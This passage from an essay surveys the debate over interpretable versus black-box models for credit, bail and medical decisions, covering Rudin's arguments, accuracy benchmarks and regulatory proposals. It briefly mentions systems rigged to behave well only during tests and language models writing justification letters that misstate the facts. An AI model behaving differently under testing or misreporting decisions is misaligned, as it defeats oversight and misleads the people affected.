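In Stewart's example, an automated hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the cut-off of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. She can then appeal, and the employer has to justify the difference. Removing real late payments from a loan application would also change the result, but would not be grounds for appeal. Regulators would list the changes that should make no difference, such as a different name.

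Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the resolved cases, people with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), while people without it succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%), and that one success came through public and political pressure. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Among people with access to evidence, 34 of 36 succeeded after a detailed explanation and 33 of 35 succeeded after none. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

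These figures can't show that access causes success. Lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and a strong case may persuade a judge to order disclosure. Stewart coded all the cases alone, and counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People who can do that already have a better case. The group without access is very small, and some totals differ slightly between the study's tables. Stewart accepts that selection probably explains much of the gap, and bases the proposal on the fairness argument that people should lose because their evidence is weak, not because they couldn't get any.

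People also need more than access to evidence. Stewart lists four other obstacles: receiving no explanation, having nowhere to appeal, facing reviewers who follow no clear standard, and winning without getting the error corrected. The law can be another obstacle. In six cases against online platforms, the plaintiffs had full access to evidence but lost because American law shields platforms from liability for what users post. A company could also program its system to behave well during tests, much as carmakers cheated on emissions tests, so Stewart wants regulators to make unannounced checks.

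### Explanation and justification

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that credit applicants need a justification more than a technical explanation. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge must set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to describe which neurons fired while she decided the case. If she relied on an expert, she can't just report that the expert had decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard. He calls technical explanations alone a "regulatory fiction" that satisfies the rules on paper without helping consumers.

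A technical explanation might give the loan applicant the SHAP contribution of her late payments as −0.417. A justification would identify the late payments on her file, cite the lending policy that makes them grounds for refusal, and explain why the lender considers that policy relevant to repayment. She could then dispute the record, the way the lender applied its policy, or the policy itself.

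But a justification can be persuasive without giving the real reasons for a decision. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with added rules to keep the drafts accurate, though such models have already produced convincing letters that stated the opposite of the facts. The lender still needs an accurate technical account of the decision to make sure that the reasons it defends are the ones that led to the refusal.

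### Does an interpretable model make a challenge easier?

An interpretable model removes some of these obstacles. If the lender publishes its loan rule, the applicant can see that late payments alone are enough for a refusal, so she knows which entry to check first. She can work out what the model would do with the correct data without asking the lender for what-if access. She can also see that the rule leaves out why someone paid late, so she knows to explain her reasons in her appeal.

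Developers can also prevent some conflicts with common sense. Singh and Castillo restricted their point scores so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's predicted risk. A lender could similarly ensure that asking for a larger loan never improves an applicant's chances.

However, one readable model doesn't show whether other equally good models would have decided differently. To find out, the applicant would need the lender to build and compare those models, as she would with a black box. Górski adds that even interpretable models usually take some skill to read.

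A readable rule can also be wrong about the person it is applied to. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a second tree on the German credit records, with at most three questions on any path. It classified 73% of applicants correctly, compared with 70% for approving everyone. One of its rules refused people with certain types of checking account who wanted a loan for more than 31 months. The rule applied to one applicant whom the records list as a good credit risk. She could have read the rule, confirmed that she met both conditions and worked out the same result, but the tree would still have refused her. To get the loan, she would have needed evidence from outside the model and someone at the bank with the authority to act on it.

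## Do interpretable models predict less accurately?

Whether a readable model predicts less accurately than a black box depends on the data and on how well the readable model is built. A lender may choose a black box if it expects the black box to make fewer mistakes, since the lender loses money when borrowers default and hurts applicants when it rejects people who would have repaid. If the readable model is less accurate, using it lets everyone get a clear explanation, but more people get a wrong decision.

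### The supposed trade-off

The best-known statement of the view that interpretable models predict less accurately comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who invented random forests. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote in 2001, and he called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

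DARPA's 2016 call for proposals for its explainable AI programme included a chart in which methods that were easier to explain performed worse. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also doubts that any fair experiment would produce this pattern, since it would be unreasonable to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 and attribute the difference in performance to interpretability.

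Rudin thinks Breiman made a similar comparison. His simple models were linear formulas and trees from his own CART algorithm. Optimised trees and additive models can be much more accurate than these, but computers at the time couldn't search for the best small tree.

She limits her claim to tabular data with meaningful features and noisy outcomes. For most problems of this kind, she argues, a well-built simple model predicts about as well as a complex one. Outcomes are noisy when the features don't fully determine them. For example, two borrowers with identical files may behave differently because one later falls ill, and no model can predict both outcomes correctly from the file alone.

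### Cases in which simple models kept up

The most famous case is COMPAS. Rudin reports that the three-rule list from CORELS has rates of false alarms and missed arrests similar to those of COMPAS on the Broward County records. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid also matched the accuracy of COMPAS with a linear formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions.

These results show that COMPAS, a secret tool with more than 130 inputs, had no visible advantage over predictions based on a few facts about a person. They are weaker evidence about complexity, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, according to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. Better evidence comes from other studies she cites, in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted rearrest about equally well for many types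 of crime.

A long list of inputs can also make a model less accurate in use than in tests. Rudin notes that typing errors are common in COMPAS forms and have sometimes determined bail decisions. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), promptly published a reply to Breiman's paper with a counterexample from credit scoring. He had found that every model with 27 to 36 features performed the same on test data. He tried adding adjustments for particular groups of borrowers, but nothing improved on his scorecard, which slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that the scorecard was an exception.

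In 2018 FICO ran a competition and instructed entrants to build a black box for predicting credit defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her collaborators submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the data.

Rudin's work on New York's power grid suggests that readability can even improve accuracy. From 2007 her team tried to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode, using dispatchers' notes and cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments helped the team abandon false assumptions and correct the dataset, which improved the predictions significantly.

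Rudin helped build the rule list, the prize-winning credit model and the power-grid models, and she chose these examples to make her case. They show that interpretability does not always reduce accuracy, but not how often it does.

### Why noise helps simple models

Rudin's theoretical argument uses the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the same data about equally well. She argues that if this set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

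The loan table shows how noise enlarges the set. Suppose the loan rule captures the true pattern of who repays, but chance reverses the outcome for a share *q* of the applicants in every row. A model that decides some rows differently from the rule is wrong about everyone there who follows the pattern, but right about everyone whose outcome chance reversed. Compared with the rule, it therefore makes this many extra mistakes:

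**extra errors = share of applicants it decides differently × (1 − 2q)**

A simpler rule that approves everyone who has no late payments differs from the loan rule in one of eight rows. The table has 256 possible models, and the last column shows how many have an error rate within five percentage points of the best.

| Outcomes reversed by chance | Errors of the loan rule | Errors of the simpler rule | Models within five points |
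|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 1 |
| 20% | 20% | 27.5% | 1 |
| 30% | 30% | 35% | 9 |
| 40% | 40% | 42.5% | 37 |

With no noise, only the loan rule itself is accurate enough. When chance reverses 40% of outcomes, changing the decision in one row lowers accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, so any model that differs from the loan rule in up to two rows is accurate enough. There are 37 such models, including the simpler rule.

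The effect is stronger for a real lender, who doesn't know the true pattern and has only a sample of past loans. Suppose the disputed row contains 25 past borrowers and each outcome has a 40% chance of being reversed. The simpler rule then has about a 15% chance of fitting that row better than the true pattern.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr developed the general argument, which Rudin summarises in roughly these steps:

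1. Noise makes a model's measured errors vary more from one sample to another.
2. A complex model can fit these accidents of the past data, so it does worse on new cases.
3. The developer notices and restricts the search to simpler models.
4. In this smaller collection, a larger share of the models perform about equally well.
5. Simple functions can approximate complicated ones. If the good models form a large enough region, there will be simple models close to some of them that predict nearly as well.

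A standard result in Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, helps to explain the second and third steps. If a developer chooses among M models using n past cases, then with probability 1 − δ every one of them satisfies

**error on new cases ≤ error on past cases + √[ (log M + log(1/δ)) / 2n ]**

With 1,000 past loans and a probability of 95%, the last term is 5.0 percentage points for the eight models of the loan table that use at most one feature, 6.5 points for all 256 models, and about 18 points for the 21²⁰ point cards that RiskSLIM can build from 20 features. These are guaranteed limits, and the real difference is usually smaller, but they show why searching more models requires more data for the result to be trustworthy.

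The Rashomon argument assumes that there is enough noise and that the simpler kind of model can approximate the complex kind. It concludes only that an accurate simple model is likely to exist. That model may be hard to find, and a lay person may still not understand it. Whether two models are "about equally good" also depends on how much error someone will tolerate. At 40% noise, a lender with a million applicants would make 25,000 more mistakes with the simpler rule than with the loan rule.

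Images and language don't meet the first assumption. The pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a chair, much as the features determine the answer in the top row of the table, so noise can't explain a model's errors. This is why complex neural networks can have a large advantage on this kind of data, and Rudin accepts that they do.

### What larger comparisons found

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) is an independent comparison of 33 methods on the same 14 datasets of loan defaults. It scores each method by how often the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

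The table compares three of the methods. Logistic regression is the straight-line formula that the credit industry still uses as its reference. CatBoost is a leading form of boosted trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones. TabPFN-3 is a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables. Given a lender's past loans and their outcomes, it predicts the outcomes of new loans without further training. For the last three columns, Baesens and colleagues removed records from some of the datasets to make the data smaller or defaults rarer.

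| Method | All 14 datasets | Only 750 loans | 15% of borrowers default | 0.25% default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.673 | 0.716 | 0.689 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.677 | 0.770 | 0.683 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 0.700 | 0.783 | 0.718 |

On average, the black boxes were better. Out of 100 pairs, each with one defaulter and one repayer, TabPFN-3 would rank about five more correctly than logistic regression, and it beat logistic regression on every dataset. But with 750 loans, logistic regression did almost as well as CatBoost, and when defaults were extremely rare it did slightly better. This roughly fits the Rashomon argument, because there was too little information to justify a complicated model.

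The gaps were wider in predicting how much of a loan the lender would lose after a default. Linear regression, the counterpart of logistic regression for amounts, explained 34% of the variation in losses, compared with 49% for CatBoost and 54% for TabPFN-3.

Although loan defaults are noisy, the neural network TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 credit datasets. Rudin's 2025 claim that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems "because they can't" was therefore too strong. TabPFN-3's average lead was small, and Baesens and colleagues estimated a 43% probability that the two models are equivalent for practical purposes. They suggest that the network benefits from what it learned from other tables, particularly when a lender has few records. The Rashomon argument concerns models that perform about equally well on one dataset, so knowledge from outside that dataset may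 favour one of them.

However, the black box, TabPFN-3, underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, whereas logistic regression was off by less than 0.1 points on average. This matters little to a lender that only ranks applicants, but a lot to one deciding how much money to set aside for losses. Lenders can correct such a bias in a separate step.

None of this settles the argument with Rudin, because Baesens and colleagues didn't test optimised trees, additive models or optimised scorecards. Logistic regression uses the straight lines that she considers too simple. They also kept each dataset fixed, so nobody could find a fault in the data by reading a model and then correct it, as the New York engineers did.

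#### How good are the better readable models?

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested the kinds of model that the credit study left out, comparing interpretable methods on 216 real datasets from many fields. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) performed best overall. It is an additive model, developed at Microsoft Research, that uses boosting to learn a curve for each feature.

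On the 79 datasets with yes/no outcomes, the EBM had only a slight lead. Optimised sparse trees, ordinary trees and logistic regression performed similarly overall. The best model varied between datasets, and the researchers couldn't predict it from measures such as a dataset's size or number of features. The differences were large on the 137 datasets where the target was a number. The EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation, did best, and the straight-line models were near the bottom. Linear regression's poor result on loan losses may therefore be partly due to its use of straight lines, which not all readable models use.

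Billa and colleagues also found that methods searching for an especially small model took much longer to train. The extra time matters less for a lender that trains a scoring model occasionally than for a company that retrains one every hour.

They didn't include boosted trees or neural networks, so their study can't show how far the best readable models fall short of black boxes. Other work is encouraging but less precise. Billa and colleagues describe Kruschel and colleagues' earlier comparison of additive models as strong evidence against a trade-off. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) repeats the common claim that EBMs are about as accurate as random forests and XGBoost, another form of boosted trees. On the credit data, random forests averaged 0.739 and XGBoost 0.725. An additive model that matched them would be closer to CatBoost than logistic regression was, but still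 behind TabPFN-3.

Additive models lose accuracy when many features matter only in combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes this loss of accuracy, but also finds additive models competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Suppose people repay if they have exactly one of two features. An additive model with one curve per feature must get at least one of the four combinations wrong, while a tree with four leaves can get them all right. Adding a term for the pair fixes this, but a model with terms only for pairs would still fail on a similar pattern across three features.

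The shape of the curves is also partly a matter of choice. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that several additive models can predict about equally well and still produce quite different curves. A lender could therefore pick the version that customers find easiest to read, with almost no loss of accuracy. But two lenders with the same data could then show applicants noticeably different pictures of how age or income affects risk.

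#### Making the pretrained network easier to inspect

According to *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), TabPFN v2, an earlier version of TabPFN-3, has no built-in interpretability and can be explained only with post-hoc tools. A lender that switched to such a network for its accuracy would face all the problems of post-hoc explanation.

Researchers have tried to make neural networks interpretable without losing accuracy by changing only the last step. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents KernelICL, which predicts by taking a weighted average of past outcomes. If the weights on three past borrowers were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first had defaulted, the predicted risk would be 50%. The lender can see how much each past case counted. On 55 datasets, KernelICL was right 82.88% of the time,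 within 0.2% of TabICL, the pretrained network it builds on.

That is a very small loss, but the explanation is also partial. The weights depend on how similar two people are, which the network computes from lists of numbers that nobody can interpret. The refused applicant could learn that the lender compared her mainly with a certain defaulter, but not which of her features made them similar.

### Interpretable models for images

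*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, argues that researchers can make even image models more interpretable without losing accuracy. One approach imitates a birdwatcher who points to a bird's head and throat to explain what species it is. Rudin describes a network by Chen, Li and colleagues that works as follows:

1. During training, the network picks out parts of the training photographs as typical examples, or prototypes, of each species.
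2. Given a new photograph, it looks for parts that resemble its prototypes and scores each resemblance.
3. It adds up the weighted scores for each species and chooses the species with the highest total.

Rudin reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on, although they are harder to train. When a prototype network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow, a user can see that it matched the bird's head, throat and feathers to those of sparrows in its training photographs, and these matches determine the result.

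The accuracy figures come from the method's developers, and recognising birds is easier to explain than reading an X-ray. People also can't follow how the network computes the resemblance, so a patient couldn't tell in what way her scan was supposed to resemble someone else's.

### Interpretable language models

Language models are the hardest case, because their abilities depend on very large networks trained on huge amounts of text. The most ambitious attempt to make one interpretable is Steerling-8B, which has a layer of named concepts between the network and its output.

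To create that layer, Madsen and colleagues collected descriptive tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a program to label over a trillion words and word pieces with these concepts. Steerling-8B learned to predict the labels while learning to predict missing words. The concept layer accounts for about 4% of the model's eight billion adjustable numbers.

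To measure how much the concept layer affected performance, the researchers trained language models of various sizes with and without it, using amounts of computation that varied by a factor of about 1,000. The layer made performance slightly worse, but the difference didn't grow as the models got larger. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and used them for more of their output. If that pattern continues, interpretability would not reduce performance any more in the largest models, but the models tested were far smaller.

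Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used between two and sixteen times as much computation in training. Some of the gap presumably comes from Steerling-8B's smaller amount of training, and the models also differed in their data and design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of interpretability on accuracy. The experiments with and without the concept layer are better evidence of that effect, although the company that built the model ran them.

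Steerling-8B has 33,000 concepts, too many for anyone to read through, so it is "interpretable" in a weaker sense than a rule list is. If it wrote a loan decision, the lender could suppress a concept and see whether the decision changed. But the refused applicant couldn't check the whole calculation herself, as she can with the loan rule.

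## Should high-stakes decisions be restricted to interpretable models?

If a readable model predicts as well as a black box, a court or a bank has little reason to use the black box. Rudin wants governments to ban black boxes in such cases for some high-stakes decisions. Her critics mostly dispute how often readable models match black boxes, and whether readability has any value when they don't.

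### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, Rudin's case runs roughly like this:

1. For most high-stakes predictions from tabular data, an interpretable model can be about as accurate as a black box.
2. Post-hoc explanations of a black box are sometimes wrong, and the people who receive them can't tell when.
3. Professionals have to combine a model's output with facts the model doesn't have, which is harder when they can't see how it works.
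4. Long or secret calculations hide mistakes.
5. Companies profit from secrecy while other people bear the cost of the mistakes, so the market won't solve the problem.
6. People are entitled to check a decision that could change their lives.
7. Therefore, nobody should use a black box for such a decision if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

The first five premises are factual claims, and the sixth is a value judgement. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) defend it most directly in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. They think it is unfair for an error-prone system to make life-changing decisions about people who have no right to a "clear, verifiable, explanation".

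That value judgement matters more in some cases than in others. If two models make equally many mistakes, even a slight preference for readability is enough to favour the more readable one. If the black box makes fewer, someone has to decide how many extra wrong decisions readability is worth, and no experiment can settle that. On credit data, the best black box was somewhat more accurate than a linear formula, though that comparison left out the best readable models. The second premise is also too strong if it means that every explanation must be wrong, but people who receive an explanation can seldom check it.

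### Facts the model doesn't have

Suppose a judge sees a 73% risk of rearrest and knows that the defendant began drug treatment last month. Lowering the figure would account for the treatment, but would count it twice if the model already includes it. A judge using the five-item scorecard can see that treatment isn't on it. She can also see that being under 25 is worth one point, which gives her a rough sense of how large an adjustment might be reasonable.

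She still has to guess what treatment is worth, because the card doesn't say. A company could also solve part of the problem by publishing a list of the inputs to its black box. In the apartment experiments, people who could see a model's formula were worse at correcting its price for an unusual apartment. The third premise is plausible, but there is little evidence that judges or doctors make better adjustments to readable scores.

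### Mistakes in long forms

Rudin's warning that most COMPAS forms may contain an error assumes that clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a rate chosen for illustration rather than measured. Many such errors would not change the final score. Rudin and colleagues offer more persuasive evidence of actual harm, citing documented cases in which people received wrong COMPAS scores because of false criminal records and had no way to correct the scores after the decision. A clerk's typing error can therefore lead to different bail decisions for two people with the same history.

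Rudin and colleagues also found defendants in Broward County who had low scores despite long criminal records. They couldn't tell whether the cause was bad data, a faulty calculation or the formula itself, because the formula is secret.

Short, open models make such mistakes easier to find but don't prevent them. The same article mentions a transparent scoring system whose errors led to the release of someone who committed a murder while on bail. Still, a defendant can check the few facts that the CORELS rule list uses much more easily than a whole COMPAS questionnaire.

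Secrecy can also hide mistakes in a company's description of its own model. The documentation for COMPAS says that the score falls in a straight line as people get older. Rudin and colleagues tested this by plotting defendants' raw scores against their ages and looking at the lowest score at each age. These scores should belong to people with no earlier arrests or other risk factors, so the scores should differ only because of age. If the documentation were right, they would lie on a straight line.

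The researchers estimate that each extra year of age lowers the COMPAS score by 0.056 until about age 33, by 0.032 until about 50 and by 0.021 after that. Ageing from 20 to 30 would lower it by 0.56, but ageing from 55 to 65 by only 0.21. They call this a conjecture, since they lacked many of the inputs and only the company behind COMPAS can confirm it. The objection to ProPublica's analysis rests on this estimate, because the analysis assumed that each year lowers the score by the same amount.

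### Who pays for the mistakes?

A company that charges for each prediction would lose its business if courts adopted a three-line rule that anyone can use for free. Rudin points out that a prisoner might serve extra years because of a typing error while the company that designed the form loses nothing. She compares this with the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

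Her other example is BreezoMeter, a company whose secret model supplied Google with air quality ratings during California's 2018 wildfires. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models showed dangerous pollution and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders couldn't find out what had gone wrong.

These cases show that sellers can have a motive to keep models secret and little reason to build them carefully. A lender that builds its own model has more reason to be careful, because it loses money when it approves people who default. It has less reason to worry about wrongly refusing people, because they bear much of the harm.

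### The asthma rule

The best-known example of a readable model preventing harm comes from a mid-1990s project, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients.

Neural networks were the most accurate at predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a network assigned the higher risk to the patient who died 86% of the time on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But another method in the project produced if-then rules, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

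The pattern was real, but only because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have denied them the care that was keeping them alive.

The readable rules revealed this mistake, although Padmanabhan and colleagues retell it as a black box's. The original researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same data. They could have repaired a network, for example by removing asthma from its inputs, but they rejected the networks because they didn't know what else might need repairing. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and a network might have learned to send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one number.

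Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with some terms for pairs of features on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. This time readability cost nothing, as the share of correctly ranked pairs shows:

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.3% |
| Random forest | 84.6% |
| Boosted trees | 84.9% |
| Additive model | 85.4% |
| Additive model with pairs | 85.8% |

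The new model contained the asthma pattern again. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because they had received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rules from the 1990s had included nothing about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had noticed those dangers. Reading a model reveals only that model's patterns, and a black box trained on the same data may have learned others.

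The asthma rule was also correct for patients who receive the usual care. Caruana (2022) accepts this in a set of slides, describing the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but unsafe for treatment decisions. A careful team might have spotted the problem by asking how the hospital had treated the patients in its records, but in this case a strange rule made it visible.

### Two proposals

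Rudin's stronger proposal is that, for certain high-stakes decisions, "no black box should be deployed" when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in such cases could count as false advertising. To keep developers interested, a government or charity could pay them a lump sum for an interpretable model and release it to the public. She thinks the rule could end the sale of secret models for predicting rearrest, and possibly for credit scoring, but warns that applying it too broadly might drive companies away from useful work.

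Her weaker proposal would let organisations introduce black boxes if they reported how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital could then see that a black box detects, say, two more cases in a thousand and decide whether that is worth giving up a model its doctors can understand.

Both proposals depend on a fair search for the best interpretable model. A company that wants to sell a black box could search half-heartedly and report that no interpretable model came close. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, but critics would need the company's data to find a better one. A regulator would also have to decide how close two models' performance must be to count as equal. In the credit comparison, logistic regression slightly beat one leading black box when defaults were extremely rare but lost to it on average, so the same kind of black box might be banned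 at one lender and legal at another.

In the pneumonia case, the asthma pattern was real in the hospital records, so a black box that had learned it would probably score better on those records than a readable model from which doctors had removed it. A regulator who compared only these scores could exempt the dangerous model from the ban because it looked more accurate.

A requirement for interpretability could instead apply case by case. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system for allocating donated kidneys in which interpretable rules decide some cases and defer the rest. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, the rules decided 93.5% of them. When XGBoost, a black-box model, decided the deferred kidneys, the average penalty for wrong decisions was 9.1% higher than when XGBoost decided them all. The rules added essentially nothing to the penalty where two interpretable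 models both certified the decision, and most of the increase came from kidneys that only one of them certified. A regulator could therefore require interpretable decisions where they add little to the penalty. The test used historical data, which, according to the study, is not enough to show that a system would make good recommendations in future.

### Is tested accuracy more important?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, whether a tool works matters more than whether anyone can explain it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) set out his case and reply to it in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Less accurate diagnostic tools put patients at risk, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal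 prejudice" unless there is evidence of a compensating benefit. A study with citizens' juries gives him some support, since participants were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

London's objection counts against a general ban on black boxes, and against doctors who would choose an interpretable tool regardless of how many diagnoses it missed. It doesn't apply to Rudin's stronger proposal, which covers only cases where an interpretable model and a black box are equally accurate.

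Hatherley and colleagues argue that accurate outputs help patients only if doctors use them well. Experts often reject an algorithm after seeing it make even a minor mistake, particularly if they find it opaque. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, a black-box model in 90% and an interpretable model in 87%. If doctors adopt the black box's answer in a random 40% of cases and rely on their own judgment in the rest, they will be right 84% of the time. If they instead adopt the interpretable model's answer in a random 80% of cases, they will be right 85.6% of the time, even though that model is less accurate.

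The result depends on how often doctors follow each tool. In the apartment experiments, people followed a clear model and a black box about equally, which would favour the black box here. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that a readable model will sometimes be better for patients, and they don't want to rule out black boxes. A trial comparing patients' health under each tool would be a better guide than either side's general preference, and it would meet London's standard of testing what works.

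One successful test may not be enough, however. Aspirin is the same drug in every hospital, but Rudin notes that a model's accuracy can drop substantially when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) reviews published comparisons of simple and complex models and finds that the simple ones did better in 80% of the cases where conditions had changed. That figure may not apply widely, because many fields don't report such comparisons and the article notes publication bias in the ones it found. Hospitals still have good reason to repeat the tests on their own patients.

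Some writers would keep black-box models and add explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand how a system behaves, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions. This may be true for particular tasks, but across many experiments, people given the AI's advice with an explanation were almost no more accurate than people given the advice alone.

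### Are human decision makers any clearer?

Like opaque models, judges and loan officers can't show anyone the process that produces their decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics overestimate how transparent people are and therefore hold machines to an unrealistic standard. People explain each other's actions by citing beliefs and aims, and the authors recommend explaining algorithms the same way instead of describing their internal design. A loan applicant might be told, "The system is meant to avoid borrowers who won't repay, and it treats late payments as a warning sign."

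Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people, but denies that this makes it equally acceptable. Human minds are hidden in similar ways, and society has long experience of their prejudices. AI systems have different training data and goals, and they change quickly, so they might discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for. Hill also considers an AI that destroys humanity while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal, but the worry about discrimination is more relevant to decisions about credit or bail.

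Hill offers no measurements to show that human decisions are more uniform or safer, and two judges can treat similar defendants very differently. A simpler reply to the charge of a double standard is that a court can't replace an opaque judge with an equally good one whose reasoning everyone can read, but it may be able to replace COMPAS with a rule list. Asking for a readable model isn't unfair when doing so doesn't reduce accuracy. If it does, the comparison with people has more force, because rejecting the black box may leave the decision to someone who is less accurate and no easier to understand.

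### Gaming, trade secrets and cost

*Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* lists several objections to full transparency, including loss of privacy if datasets become public, loss of companies' competitive edge, and "gaming", in which people exploit a published rule. The privacy objection applies mainly to publishing data. Publishing the loan rule, for instance, would reveal nothing about any past borrower.

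Rudin answers the objection about gaming by arguing that people can exploit a score only if it is poorly designed. If the lender published its rule and applicants began paying their bills on time to satisfy it, both sides would gain. But an applicant who planned to leave her job could wait until she got the loan, which would satisfy the test for steady income without making her a safer borrower. COMPAS would be easier to exploit, because its questionnaire asks defendants how hard they find it to get a job above the minimum wage, and anyone who knew the scoring could choose the more favorable answer. Rudin's reply works for facts that people can change only by becoming a lower risk, but it works badly for fraud detection, where criminals would study the rule to avoid it.

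Rudin and colleagues accept that a company such as Northpointe, which spent years developing COMPAS, can reasonably expect some trade secret protection. But they argue that courts do not need to offer it, because academics have produced models that predict rearrest just as accurately at no cost to the justice system. This argument is harder to extend to fields where only companies hold the data.

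Interpretable models can also be expensive to build. They require computation and a developer who knows the field, and many organisations employ nobody with the right training. Rudin thinks that when the stakes are high, a flawed model would cost more than the analysts' time. That is probably true of a bail tool used on thousands of people. A small lender might struggle to afford the work, although it could use a published model.

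### What would count as interpretable?

A legal ban on uninterpretable models would have to define "interpretable", and Rudin says no single definition can suit every field. She uses the term for a range of models, from those whose features people can understand together to those with only a light restriction, such as having to give a higher output whenever a certain feature rises. A company could add one such restriction to a neural network and call the result interpretable.

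*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) finds no universal mathematical definition of interpretability either. It separates a model's structure from the meaning of its variables, because a short decision tree doesn't help people who can't tell what its questions refer to. A regulator might do better to define interpretability by what a particular reader must be able to do. For consumer credit, the test could be whether most applicants can work out their own result from a one-page description and their file.

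### Images and text

*Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) argues for medical models that are interpretable by their structure, but concedes that scores and rules simple enough for doctors to calculate by hand may be too inaccurate for complex data such as scans. Rudin and Carlson are more confident and say readers can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even in place of a deep neural network. Rudin is more careful in her own article, where she says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box but allows that one could exist.

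These claims rely on a broad definition of interpretability. A network that compares parts of a scan with typical examples shows a doctor more than an ordinary network does, but the doctor can't recalculate its result. If a ban on uninterpretable models still allowed such networks, patients would get much less from it than borrowers would from a published rule.

For text, Leonelli thinks language models have already closed off the choice that Rudin wants organisations to make. He proposes letting the language model read documents but moving the reasoning to a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how facts affect one another's probabilities. For a benefit claim, the system would work as follows:

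1. Experts decide in advance which facts matter, such as employment, income and residency, and how they are related.
2. A language model reads the claimant's documents and proposes a value for each fact.
3. The Bayesian network checks whether the values are consistent, and sends the language model back to the documents if they aren't.
4. The network calculates the probability that the person is eligible and records each step.
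5. A language model puts the result into plain words.

If the language model had recorded seasonal work as permanent employment, the claimant could find that entry and dispute it. Leonelli describes an untested design, and he considers the second step an unsolved problem because ordinary language doesn't fit neatly into fixed categories. The final letter could also misstate the result, as letters based on SHAP values sometimes did.

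### What regulators ask for

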